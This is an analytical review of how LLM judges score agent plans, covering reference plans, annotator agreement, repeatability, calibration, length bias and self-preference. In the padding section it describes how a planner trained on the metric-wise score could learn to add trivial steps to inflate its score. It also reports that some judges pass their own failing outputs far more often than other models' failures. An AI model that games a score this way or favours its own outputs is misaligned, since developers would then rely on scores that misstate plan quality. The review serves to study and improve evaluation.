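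A planner might also score higher if its plans resemble those of the model that revised the references. GPT-4o, which revised them, was also one of the fourteen planners and came second on the one-shot evaluator. But it also came second on the metric-wise evaluator, which depends less on the reference, and Nova Lite came twelfth on both despite having written first drafts of the references. All the planners also saw example plans in their prompts, so they could all copy the style. I expect any advantage to be small, but the rankings can't rule one out. One test would be to have a different model revise the references and check whether GPT-4o's rank changes.

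### How far people agree on the best plan

For the validation queries, Nathan and colleagues had two annotators do each task independently.

| What the annotators produced | Items | Agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for one criterion at a time | 1,680 | 90.9% | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |
| Overall rating of a plan | 80 | 86.4% | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |
| Their own best plan for a query | 80 | 83.1% | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) |
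| Fault labels for a step | 400 | 84.6% | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
| A repaired version of a plan | 160 | 80.2% | 0.66 (0.60–0.72) |

People agreed most when applying a narrow rule and somewhat less when writing or repairing a plan. The intervals for overall ratings and best plans overlap too much to say which is harder to agree on.

The figures for best plans are odd because the researchers used the one-shot evaluator to measure the plans' similarity. It scored annotator A's plan against B's, then B's against A's. The researchers averaged the two F1 scores and converted the result to one of the seven tiers. If a pair fell below "Very Good", a senior annotator decided what the reference should be.

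This procedure gives one tier per pair of plans, but kappa compares two labels, and the paper doesn't explain where the second one comes from. If the two labels are the ratings from the two directions, they should nearly always agree, however different the plans are, because swapping the plans swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. The 0.70 would then measure the judge's consistency rather than the annotators' agreement.

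83.1% of 80 queries isn't a whole number, so the figure may be an average F1. If so, an expert's best plan would typically rate only "Good" against a colleague's, just short of the 85% needed for "Very Good", and a planner as good as the annotators would miss the top two tiers on many queries. If the figure is closer to a share of matching pairs, about one query in six has a second expert answer that the reference excludes. In either case, a planner couldn't realistically reach 100%, so o3-mini's 49.75% in the top two tiers is a little better than it looks.

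The real ceiling may be even lower. Both annotators belonged to the same in-house team and followed the same guidelines, which ask for a minimal plan whose steps each do one thing, so experts from elsewhere would probably agree less. The one-shot judge also tended to score too high near the top of the scale, which would make the annotators' plans look more alike than they were.

### Using the reference as evidence

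A judge can consult a reference plan without requiring the generated plan to match it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 4,209 test cases from 22 domains, some of which include images or video. In 1,109 cases a model must write a complete plan before acting, and in 900 it must choose the next one to three actions in a task already in progress. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools (1,500), a broken tool (300) or a task that can't be done (400).

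The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, gives three kinds of verdict in a single call:

- whether the plan is correct, meaning that it is logically sound, executable and meets every goal
- a grade of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which separates near misses from hopeless plans
- which of six errors it contains: misunderstanding the goal, stopping early or leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing tools or facts

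The references started as records of completed tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthened many of the tasks and wrote new solutions for them. After automatic checks, two of three author-reviewers examined each of the 1,109 whole-plan cases. Claude then condensed each approved solution into a plan, which Sun and colleagues describe as one feasible solution and not necessarily the best. Although Claude wrote the references, it got 64.1% of whole plans right, behind GPT-5 (74.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (71.3%).

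Sun and colleagues tested how much the judge relies on the reference by comparing its verdicts, with and without the reference, to human labels on 720 responses. The counts in the second and third rows below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 92.22% | 80.83% |
| Flawed responses accepted | 44 of 307 | 96 of 307 |
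| Correct responses rejected | 12 of 413 | 42 of 413 |
| Average error in the grade | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| Agreement on error types | 89.74% | 81.43% |

The judge rejected 42 correct responses without the reference and only 12 with it, even though a reference could lead a judge to reject good plans that differ from it. The reference seems to have helped the judge interpret the task as well as find faults.

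The benefit of giving the judge a reference may be smaller than it looks. The annotators, who were also the authors, evidently had the references too, because they recorded which correct responses departed from them. A judge with the same information would naturally agree with the annotators more often. The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the reference. Gemini 3 Pro without a reference agreed with people more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with one (78.61%).

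The agreement on error types is relevant to the question of separate prompts, because this all-in-one prompt did far better than the contact-centre one. But most responses don't contain most of the errors, so a judge could score well on this measure by rarely reporting any.

### Does the judge accept a different plan?

Sun and colleagues tell the judge that departing from the reference is not in itself an error. It can report faulty logic only if it finds a defect, such as a missing prerequisite, a step that uses a result before it is available, or a circular dependency. If the whole plan takes a fundamentally different route, the judge must work out why. In one variant of the benchmark, where some tools do the work of two or three others at lower cost, it must give full marks to a valid plan that is cheaper than the reference. The contact-centre judge would count such a merged step as wrong.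 Each rule suits its setting, since the contact-centre tools handle combined requests badly.

The instructions aren't entirely consistent. The prompt allows a valid plan to differ from the expert's, but one description of the 0.8 grade still requires the plan to follow the expert's logic closely. For next-step predictions, the judge must also treat any doubt as an error, and an unfamiliar route gives it more reasons to doubt.

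The researchers therefore checked whether judges accept correct responses that differ from the reference. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the annotators that a response was correct.

| Judge | Differs from the reference (54) | Follows the reference (213) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 90.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro rejected four responses in each group. That is a higher rate among responses that differed from the reference plan, but the counts are too small to be sure of the difference. GPT-5 rejected the differing responses at a lower rate. These results show no consistent penalty for differing from the reference, and any penalty is far smaller than under a rule that requires steps to match.

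About a fifth of these correct responses (54 of 267) departed from the reference, which gives a rough idea of how common alternative solutions are. A judge that accepted only the reference solution would have rejected all 54. The true share could be higher or lower, because the 720 responses included about 413 correct ones and the paper doesn't explain how it chose these 267.

The test covers only correct responses. A reference could also lead a judge to accept a flawed plan because it resembles the reference. Comparing error rates for flawed plans that do and don't resemble the reference would show whether this happens.

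### Aligning steps in both directions

Evaluators can also keep comparing steps but record how they differ. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* does this for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the essential points of each task. GPT-5 nano turned these into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. A language model then sorted each human step into one of four categories and looked for generated steps with no human counterpart.

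The main planner, also GPT-5 nano, wrote plans both in ordinary language and in PDDL, the formal planning language.

| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched perfectly | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Partly matched | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Split into several steps | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Generated steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The generated plans omitted few of the human steps, and the most common difference was that the planner split one human step into several. The human plans averaged 3.04 steps, the ordinary-language plans 5.51, and the PDDL plans 4.39.

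A rough calculation from these averages gives the same plans very different ratings depending on whether split and partial matches count. If only perfect matches count, the ordinary-language plans have an F1 of about 43% and the PDDL plans about 55%, which would be "Very Bad" and "Bad" on the contact-centre scale. If split and partial matches count too, the figures are about 81% and 91%, or "Good" and "Very Good".

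Alignment still treats the human plan as the standard. One generated plan for finding a video game walkthrough included a fallback search in case the first found nothing. The human plan had no such step, so the fallback search counted as unmatched, although it might be a sensible precaution. There is also no category for a generated step that accomplishes what two human steps do.

A better plan can also match the reference less closely. After the agents tried the tasks and revised their plans once, perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, yet the agents completed more tasks. The revised plans could use what the agents had learned about the websites, which the human plans didn't reflect.

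### One query, two good plans

A query in one of the prompts from Nathan and colleagues asks what percentage of calls required a supervisor escalation, and what the average quality score was for such calls over the last year. Here are two made-up plans for it. Suppose that this one is the reference:

1. Database: find the percentage of last year's calls that required a supervisor.
2. Database: find the average quality score of last year's calls that required a supervisor.
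3. Synthesis: combine (1) and (2).

A planner writes this one instead:

1. Database: fetch the IDs of last year's calls that required a supervisor.
2. Database: find what percentage of last year's calls the calls in (1) make up.
3. Database: find the average quality score of the calls in (1).
4. Synthesis: combine (2) and (3).

Both plans answer the question, but the reference can run both database queries at once, while the planner's version finds the calls once and reuses the list. The last column of the table gives the likely result for a damaged version in which step 3 has lost its link to step 1 and averages the scores of all calls. The verdicts assume that each judge follows its rules.

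| Method | Planner's version | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot evaluator | "Extremely Bad" | "Extremely Bad" |
| Metric-wise evaluator | 100 | 90 |
| Matching by wording alone | F1 of 86% | Up to 86% |
| Two-way alignment | Nothing missing | One step partly matched or missing |
| Judge from Sun and colleagues | Correct, grade 1 | Incorrect, faulty logic |

Under the one-shot rule, the planner's first three steps match nothing, because the reference has no step that only fetches IDs and its two database steps have no dependencies. Whether the last step matches depends on how the judge reads the step numbers, so F1 is either 0% or about 29% (2/7). This is too harsh, and it leaves no room to rate the damaged plan lower.

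Matching by wording has the opposite problem. It can pair three of the planner's four steps with the reference, for an F1 of 6/7, but may barely penalize the missing link. The metric-wise evaluator deducts 2.5 points for dependencies and 7.5 for query adherence, but the resulting score of 90 is still high for a plan that gets half the answer wrong.

### More than one reference

One remedy is to keep several references for each query, score the plan against each, and take the best score. If the planner's version above were added as a second reference, that version's F1 would rise to 100%, and the damaged version's would be at most 75%.

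Nathan and colleagues had two annotators each write a best plan for every validation query. When the plans differed, the senior annotator decided on a single reference. They could have kept both plans whenever both were sound, with little extra work.

Listing several reference plans works best for short queries, which have few good plans. If a longer query involves three independent choices with two good options each, there are eight good plans, and annotators are unlikely to write them all. Each added reference also makes it more likely that a flawed plan will match one by accident. For long plans, it is probably less work to give the judge one reference and tell it which differences matter, as Sun and colleagues did. Neither they nor Nathan and colleagues tested several references, so how many strict matching would need to be fair is an open question.

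## What a plan score tells you: calibration, repeatability and success when the plan is run

Suppose a judge gives a plan 80 out of 100. Before relying on that score, a developer needs to know whether the judge would give 80 again, whether a knowledgeable person would give a similar score, and whether plans that score 80 work better than plans that score 60. A judge can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it can give the same wrong score every time, or agree with people who are wrong about how the plan will turn out.

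### Does the judge repeat itself?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (short for "Goal-Plan-Action"), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this randomness changes judges' scores for agents, systems that plan a task and then carry it out. Each of their six main judges was Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to assess one aspect of the agent's work. The judge read a record of the whole run, without a reference plan, and scored it five times. The test set had 59 records of an agent answering research questions on the web.

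They summarised the results with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between scores for the same record and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the records. An α of 1 means the judge gives the same record the same score every time, and 0 means its scores are no more consistent than shuffled ones. The last column of the table shows how often the judge and a human annotator gave the same grade on a scale reduced to three levels.

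| What the judge grades | α over five runs | Average standard deviation | Same grade as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the run | 0.93 | 0.05 | 35.6% |
| Choice of tools | 0.91 | 0.06 | 86.8% |
| Use of tools | 0.88 | 0.07 | 72.5% |
| Following the plan | 0.83 | 0.08 | 86.4% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 0.08 | 88.1% |
| Quality of the plan | 0.63 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

Jia and colleagues give the average α as 0.77, but these six values average 0.82. Plan quality is the least stable judgment on both measures. The four grades run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.33, so a standard deviation of 0.17 is about what a judge would produce by giving a plan one grade three times and the next grade twice.

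A judge that misapplies a criterion in the same way every time will still have a high α, so repeatability alone doesn't show that its scores are accurate. The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six, but it matched the human grade only about a third of the time. Jia and colleagues suspect that it marked runs down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

α also depends on how much the records differ from one another. On a set of coding tasks, the efficiency judge's standard deviation fell to 0.04, but its α fell too, to 0.62. The likely reason is that most of the coding runs got similar scores, which made even small fluctuations large by comparison. It is therefore worth reporting the standard deviation along with α.

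Random variation is fairly easy to reduce. Averaging five independent runs would cut the standard deviation for plan quality from 0.17 to about 0.08. Jia and colleagues achieved the same reduction in a single run by having an automatic optimiser rewrite the prompt with more detailed scoring criteria, which raised α from 0.63 to 0.81. But the optimiser was set only to reduce the spread of scores, which a judge could eliminate by giving every plan full marks.

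Newer judges still vary between runs. In October 2026, Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*) had five models score the same news summaries three times on a scale from 1 to 5. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna gave different scores 25% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku ran at temperature 0, as the contact-centre judge did, so the contact-centre scores may also be quite repeatable.

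When a judge is inconsistent, the two evaluators' scores can change by very different amounts. Suppose a judge scoring the two-step draft for the refund query accepts the word "interactions" in some runs and rejects it in others. Under the published rules, the one-shot rating alternates between "Acceptable" and "Very Bad", while the metric-wise total alternates between 95 and 87.5. The metric-wise total is steadier mainly because the disputed word affects only 15 of its 100 points. This is an advantage if the word hardly matters, but if the word ruins the answer, the total should fall further.

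### Does the score match people's grades?

Calibration is how closely a score matches what it is meant to represent, usually checked against a human grade. The contact-centre judge matched human raters on 73 of 80 one-shot ratings, but the raters were applying the judge's own formula, which is an easier test than comparison with experts who use their own judgment.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) compares expert and model judgments of research plans, which are free-text proposals for investigating a scientific question. Such plans differ a good deal from lists of tool calls. For each of 100 machine-learning goals, three experts compared a plan from a small open model, Qwen3-30B, with one from a version the researchers had trained to plan better. They also marked whether each plan satisfied a list of requirements drawn from a published paper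 on the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did the same.

Each judge agreed with most experts 89% to 98% of the time when those experts said that a plan violated a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they said that the plan satisfied it. The published agreement figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items for the trained model's plans, while a majority of the judges passed only about 30%.

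A judge that fails nearly every plan will also fail nearly every bad one, so the first figure alone makes the judges look better at finding faults than they are. Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge has a milder form of this problem. It caught 10 of the 14 errors that annotators had linked to plan quality, but only 37% of the errors it flagged were on the annotators' list. Some of the others were probably real, since the researchers found that the list was incomplete.

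In Goel and colleagues' study, the experts and the judges may also have meant different things by "satisfied". The experts were lenient and usually passed an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges probably expected more. A score of "30% of requirements satisfied" would badly mislead a reader who had the experts' standard in mind, but the low scores don't show that the judges were wrong about the plans.

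The judges and experts also agreed only modestly on which of two plans was better overall. The three judges' majority verdict matched the experts' 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. GPT-5 alone did somewhat better, at 75% and 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was better than the panel, but adding two weaker judges to a good one doesn't guarantee an improvement.

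### Two grades or three

The number of levels on a grading scale can affect how often a judge agrees with people. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 303 research reports against detailed lists of criteria. On a three-level scale (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), the macro F1 between judge and human grades was 0.53 to 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", the F1 rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

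Part of that rise occurs because random guessing scores higher when there are fewer grades. A judge that guessed at random, using each grade as often as people do, would get a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. With two grades, the real judges covered on average 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 32% with three. After this correction, the two-grade score is still higher, but by 14 points instead of 19.

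Merging two grades also removes information, because a plan that answers half the manager's question gets the same mark as one that answers none of it. In this case, merging did not change the ranking of the three systems that wrote the reports, but it lowered the best system's score from 67.7% to 61.5%.

The metric-wise evaluator's criterion of query adherence also has three levels. Replacing this criterion with several yes-or-no questions might work better than merging grades. For the refund query, the evaluator could check whether the plan restricts the data to calls, applies the 30-minute limit, and looks for causes of unhappiness. The draft would pass two of these checks and fail one, and the developer would know which one it failed. No one has tested this on the contact-centre plans.

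Yes-or-no questions also need careful wording. One medical criterion in the study by Han and Kim is met only if a response does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response did ask them and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. This mistake would be less likely if questions were worded so that "yes" always meant something good.

### Clearer instructions can make judges agree on the wrong thing

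If several judges disagree about a plan, the instructions may be ambiguous. Han and Kim tested whether fixing the ambiguity helps. They split each rubric into short clauses, found the ones that five judges disagreed about most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those clauses using the judges' explanations. They used no human grades in this process. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of other clauses.

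On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from α = 0.58 to 0.65, while editing other clauses made almost no difference. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% CI −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the researchers' preset criteria. None of the three datasets contained plans.

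The same thing could happen with a plan. Suppose five judges disagree about whether "interactions" is an acceptable substitute for "calls". A model could resolve the disagreement by adding a line to the rubric that makes the two words interchangeable. All five judges would then agree, but they would be wrong by the standards of the annotators who corrected the refund plan. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

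Rewriting criteria can also reduce agreement with human grades. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand their expert-written criteria, macro F1 against those grades fell by 15 to 22 points. Adding short examples to the criteria raised it by 1 to 4 points. When Han and Kim had a whole rubric rewritten in one pass, with an instruction to add nothing new, agreement with humans barely changed, so the drop Sharma and colleagues saw probably came from the material the model added.

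### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its overall pass rate. The method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two numbers from a sample that people have graded:

- sensitivity (*Se*), the share of good plans that the judge passes
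- specificity (*Sp*), the share of flawed plans that the judge fails

If the true share of good plans is *p*, the judge passes *p* × *Se* of all plans correctly and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) by mistake. These add up to its observed pass rate, *q*. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a judge given a reference plan passed 401 of 413 correct responses and failed 263 of 307 flawed ones, so *Se* is 0.971 and *Sp* is 0.857. Suppose this judge grades 1,000 new plans and passes 500. The estimated share of good plans is (0.5 + 0.857 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.857 − 1) = 0.357 / 0.828, or 43%. The raw pass rate of 50% is too high because the judge passes about one flawed plan in seven.

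The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because *Se* and *Sp* are themselves estimates. If *n* is the number of new plans, and people graded *n*₁ good plans and *n*₀ flawed ones, the variance of *p* is approximately:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. The table shows how the margin changes with the amount of human and machine grading, assuming the same error rates throughout.

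| Plans graded by people | Plans graded by the judge | Estimated share of good plans |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1,000 | 43% ± 5 points |
| 72 | 1,000 | 43% ± 10 points |
| 72 | 10,000 | 43% ± 9 points |

With only 72 human grades, having the judge grade ten times as many plans barely reduces the uncertainty. Most of it comes from estimating how often the judge misses a flaw, because the developer has only the 31 flawed plans in the human sample to estimate this from. The formula for the margin is also only approximate for samples this small.

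The correction magnifies errors in the pass rate when a judge often disagrees with people, because its denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is then small. In the research-plan study, the denominator was about 0.3 for the majority verdict of the three judges, so the correction more than triples any such error.

The correction can also fail when the error rates come from a different planner. On the original Qwen model's plans, the three judges had a combined sensitivity of 31.6% and a specificity of 97.7%. Correcting the judges' 30% pass rate for the trained model with those rates would give 94%, ten points above the experts' figure of about 84%. The estimate is too high because the judges' sensitivity was slightly higher, at 34.9%, on the trained model's plans. A developer comparing planners should therefore have people grade a random sample of plans from each one.

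Calibration can also change while a planner is in training. Goel and colleagues rewarded their model for plans that a copy of the original Qwen model graded highly. The copy's grades kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, which were not used as rewards. A correction worked out at the start of training would not have accounted for this divergence. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the weaker judge's grades.

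The formula works only for pass-or-fail grades and only for averages, so it can't identify which of the 500 plans passed by mistake. To use it with the metric-wise evaluator, a developer would have to choose a passing mark, such as 80 out of 100, and have people decide which plans in a sample were good enough to run.

### Do better-scoring plans give better answers?

Human grades are only a substitute for results. The experts in the research-plan study predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better research 73% of the time, but nobody carried the plans out. They also found those plans less feasible than the original model's, so the prediction could easily be wrong.

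Nathan and colleagues ran some of their plans and compared the answers from three versions of the contact-centre system: one with no plan, one that executed human-checked reference plans, and one that executed plans written by a language model. A judge read the three answers to each query and chose the best, with ties allowed.

| Version | Share of queries won or tied |
|---|---|
| Human-checked plans | 58.7% |
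| No plan | 42.75% |
| Plans written by a language model | 33.33% |

The model's plans did worse than no plan, but only by 9 points, and the paper's sample size is again doubtful. The paper reports 200 queries, but its percentages fit 81, 59 and 46 wins out of 138. With so few queries, the 9-point gap could easily be chance. The 25-point gap between human-checked plans and the model's plans is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

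On a separate set of production queries, using the model's plans worked better than using no plan. The percentages reported for this test are consistent with 53 queries, not the stated 100. Together, the two tests support the claim that a good plan helps, but they don't settle whether a typical model-written plan is better than none.

Another serious limitation is that the judge of the answers had no correct answers to compare with, so its prompt told it not to worry about whether numbers were right. It rated each answer on whether it was a real attempt, whether it addressed the query, how complete it was and how much irrelevant material it contained.

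The prompt illustrates this with two answers to the query about supervisor escalations. One gives the share of calls that needed a supervisor as 12.3%, and the other gives it as 0.11%. The prompt describes both answers as valid, and its only criticism of the second is that it includes extra information. If both answers describe the same calls, at least one figure must be badly wrong, but the judge cannot determine which.

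This matters because many faults in a plan lead to a wrong number in an otherwise normal answer. A plan that averages the quality scores of all calls when the manager asked about escalated ones, or that counts emails as calls, still produces a complete and concise reply. Both evaluators try to catch such mistakes, but the test of the answers doesn't measure whether they succeed. The test is better at detecting plans that fail outright, since an error message counts as an invalid answer.

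Nathan and colleagues found that human-checked plans had higher scores and won more often, and they conclude that better planning scores go with better answers. But this compares only two groups of plans, and the human-checked plans were bound to score well because both evaluators use them as the reference. Any sensible evaluator would have ranked the two groups the same way, so the result gives no reason to prefer either the one-shot or the metric-wise evaluator.

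### When the plan isn't the problem

Even an accurate plan score can predict results only as far as the plan determines them. An agent may ignore its plan, or follow it and use a tool badly. Jia and colleagues had annotators sort the 281 known errors in their test records by cause, and some errors fell into more than one category.

| Cause | All errors (281) | High-impact errors (129) |
|---|---|---|
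| Poor plan | 14 | 3 |
| Failure to follow the plan | 65 | 52 |
| Poor choice of tool | 104 | 73 |
| Poor use of a tool | 128 | 53 |

Poor overall plan quality caused very few of the errors, and many more occurred because the agent departed from the plan. For this agent, a better plan score would have been little help in predicting success unless it also covered the choice of tools. A contact-centre plan names the tool for each step, so its score should be a better predictor. The software also runs the steps as written, so departures are less likely. But a database query can still time out, and the text-to-SQL tool can still misinterpret a sound instruction.

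When a run succeeds despite a low plan score, the agent may have abandoned the plan for something better. If so, the success isn't evidence that the judge was wrong. This is a reason to grade a plan separately from its execution, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* does.

### How to find out which evaluator predicts better

A direct test would need several plans for each query, scores from both evaluators, and answers that researchers could check against the correct figures. The most informative pairs of plans are those on which the evaluators disagree, because pairs on which they agree can't show which one judges better. If the one-shot evaluator prefers plan A and the metric-wise evaluator prefers plan B, researchers can run both plans and see which gives the better answer.

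With 100 such pairs, each from a different query and with a clear winner, the margin of error would be about 10 points. One evaluator would have to pick the better plan in about 60 or more cases for the result to be convincing. A company that already has the tools and data could manage this, but outsiders couldn't easily do it because the tools that run the plans are internal to Observe.AI.

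## Length and self-preference

A plan's score can depend on factors unrelated to its quality, such as its length and which model wrote it. The judge may favor long text, which researchers call length bias or verbosity bias, or the scoring formula may give longer plans more points even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### How padding changes a score

Suppose a manager asks how customers' mood changed during last week's refund calls. The reference plan has two steps: a database query that fetches the IDs of the calls, and a transcript search for changes of mood. A planner writes the same first step but sends the second request to the database, which can't follow changes during a call. One of the plan's two steps violates tool-prompt alignment, so the plan scores 0.5 on that criterion and gets 10 of its 20 points.

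Now suppose the planner adds three steps between those two to remove duplicates from the list of IDs, sort it and reformat it. The plan still can't answer the question, but it now has one violation in five steps rather than one in two. Its alignment score rises to 0.8, which is worth 16 points. If it gets full marks on everything else, its total rises from 90 to 96. The redundancy criterion doesn't catch the padding, because the extra steps don't repeat a database filter and their output reaches the final step.

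The same padding lowers the plan's one-shot rating from "Bad" to "Extremely Bad". One step matches the reference both before and after padding, but the plan grows from two steps to five, so F1 falls from 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, to 2/(5 + 2), or 0.29.

A plan with *n* steps and *v* violations, plus *k* extra steps without violations, scores 1 − *v*/(*n* + *k*) on a metric-wise criterion, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. If *m* steps match a reference plan of *n*\* steps, F1 is 2*m*/(*n* + *k* + *n*\*), which approaches 0 as *k* grows.

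| Steps added to the two-step plan | Metric-wise criterion | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

A planner trained on the metric-wise score could learn to add trivial steps. One trained on F1 would learn to leave out any step that isn't in the reference plan, even a useful check.

The metric-wise formula would no longer reward padding if it divided the number of violations by the number of steps in the reference plan. The score would then be 1 − *v*/*n*\*, with a minimum of 0, and the plan above would get 0.5 with or without padding. A fixed deduction for each violation would also work, but it would be harsher on queries that need long plans, since longer plans have more places to go wrong.

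### Do judges prefer longer text?

Length and quality usually go together, so researchers have to separate them to find out whether the judge itself favours length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times against a rubric, which included the official answer where the exam board had published one.

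Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. However, Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, at roughly 520 characters to 230, and their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The best and worst sets of answers both came from Luna and were almost the same length. Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding coverage rather than length itself, because a longer answer to a given question tends to cover more of the rubric.

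I find this convincing evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The averages could also be equal if Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them slightly higher scores for length. No human marked the answers, so there is no independent measure of quality.

Huang and colleagues tested four pairs of related models, each with one reasoning model, on BiasBench, which checks whether a judge is swayed by superficial qualities such as length or concreteness. The reasoning model did worse in every pair. DeepSeek-R1 got 65% right, compared with 81.25% for DeepSeek-V3, and the smallest gap was 3.75 points. Most of the scores are consistent with a test set of only 80 items, so the smaller gaps could be chance. On LLMBar, where the worse reply fails to follow the instructions, the reasoning model did better in every pair. Extra reasoning seems to help a judge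 notice an unmet requirement, but the judge can still be swayed by a reply that merely looks thorough.

Huang and colleagues used the grading schemes described earlier, which separate primary criteria from secondary ones, to reduce the problem. The version that the judge adapted to each case raised DeepSeek-R1's score on BiasBench to 97.5%. This is a reason to state in a judge's prompt that extra steps or detail don't count as merits.

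Neither study used plans. The contact-centre scores can't show whether a judge favours long plans, because the queries with long reference plans are also harder. Averaged over the fourteen planners, the metric-wise score was 79.1 for queries whose reference plan has one to four steps and 77.0 for those with five or more. That difference could come from a judge with no length bias, or from one that favours long plans but finds more faults in them.

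A better test would make each instruction wordier without changing its meaning or the number of steps. If the new wording doesn't repeat a filter or add a request, neither formula should change the score, so any rise would come from the judge. Adding steps would make it hard to separate the judge's preference for length from the effect of the formula.

### A measure of self-preference

A judge that gives its own outputs high marks isn't necessarily biased, since the outputs may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both possibilities by looking only at failures. For a judge *J* and a model *G*, the overestimation rate is:

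*O*(*J*, *G*) = criteria that *G*'s outputs fail but *J* marks as met / all criteria that *G*'s outputs fail

The self-preference ratio compares the judge's rate for itself with its average rate for unrelated models:

ratio = *O*(*J*, *J*) / average of *O*(*J*, *G*) over all *G* outside *J*'s family

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to miss a failure when the output is its own. A second version of the ratio puts other models from the judge's family in the numerator, to measure bias towards them.

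Twelve models from five families served as both judges and writers on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judges decided whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people. Because it has no definitive verdicts on the models' answers, the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the standard.

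### How large the bias is

The largest ratios were on LiveCodeBench. The table shows eight of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
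| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is under 2 because it also overlooked many of the other models' failures.

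The effect on GPT-5's score is also smaller than the ratio suggests. Its programs failed only 337 tests, and as the judge it wrongly passed 128 of them. At its error rate for unrelated models, it would have passed about 6. The other 122 add roughly 2 points to its pass rate, which could reorder two close competitors but wouldn't make a weak model look strong.

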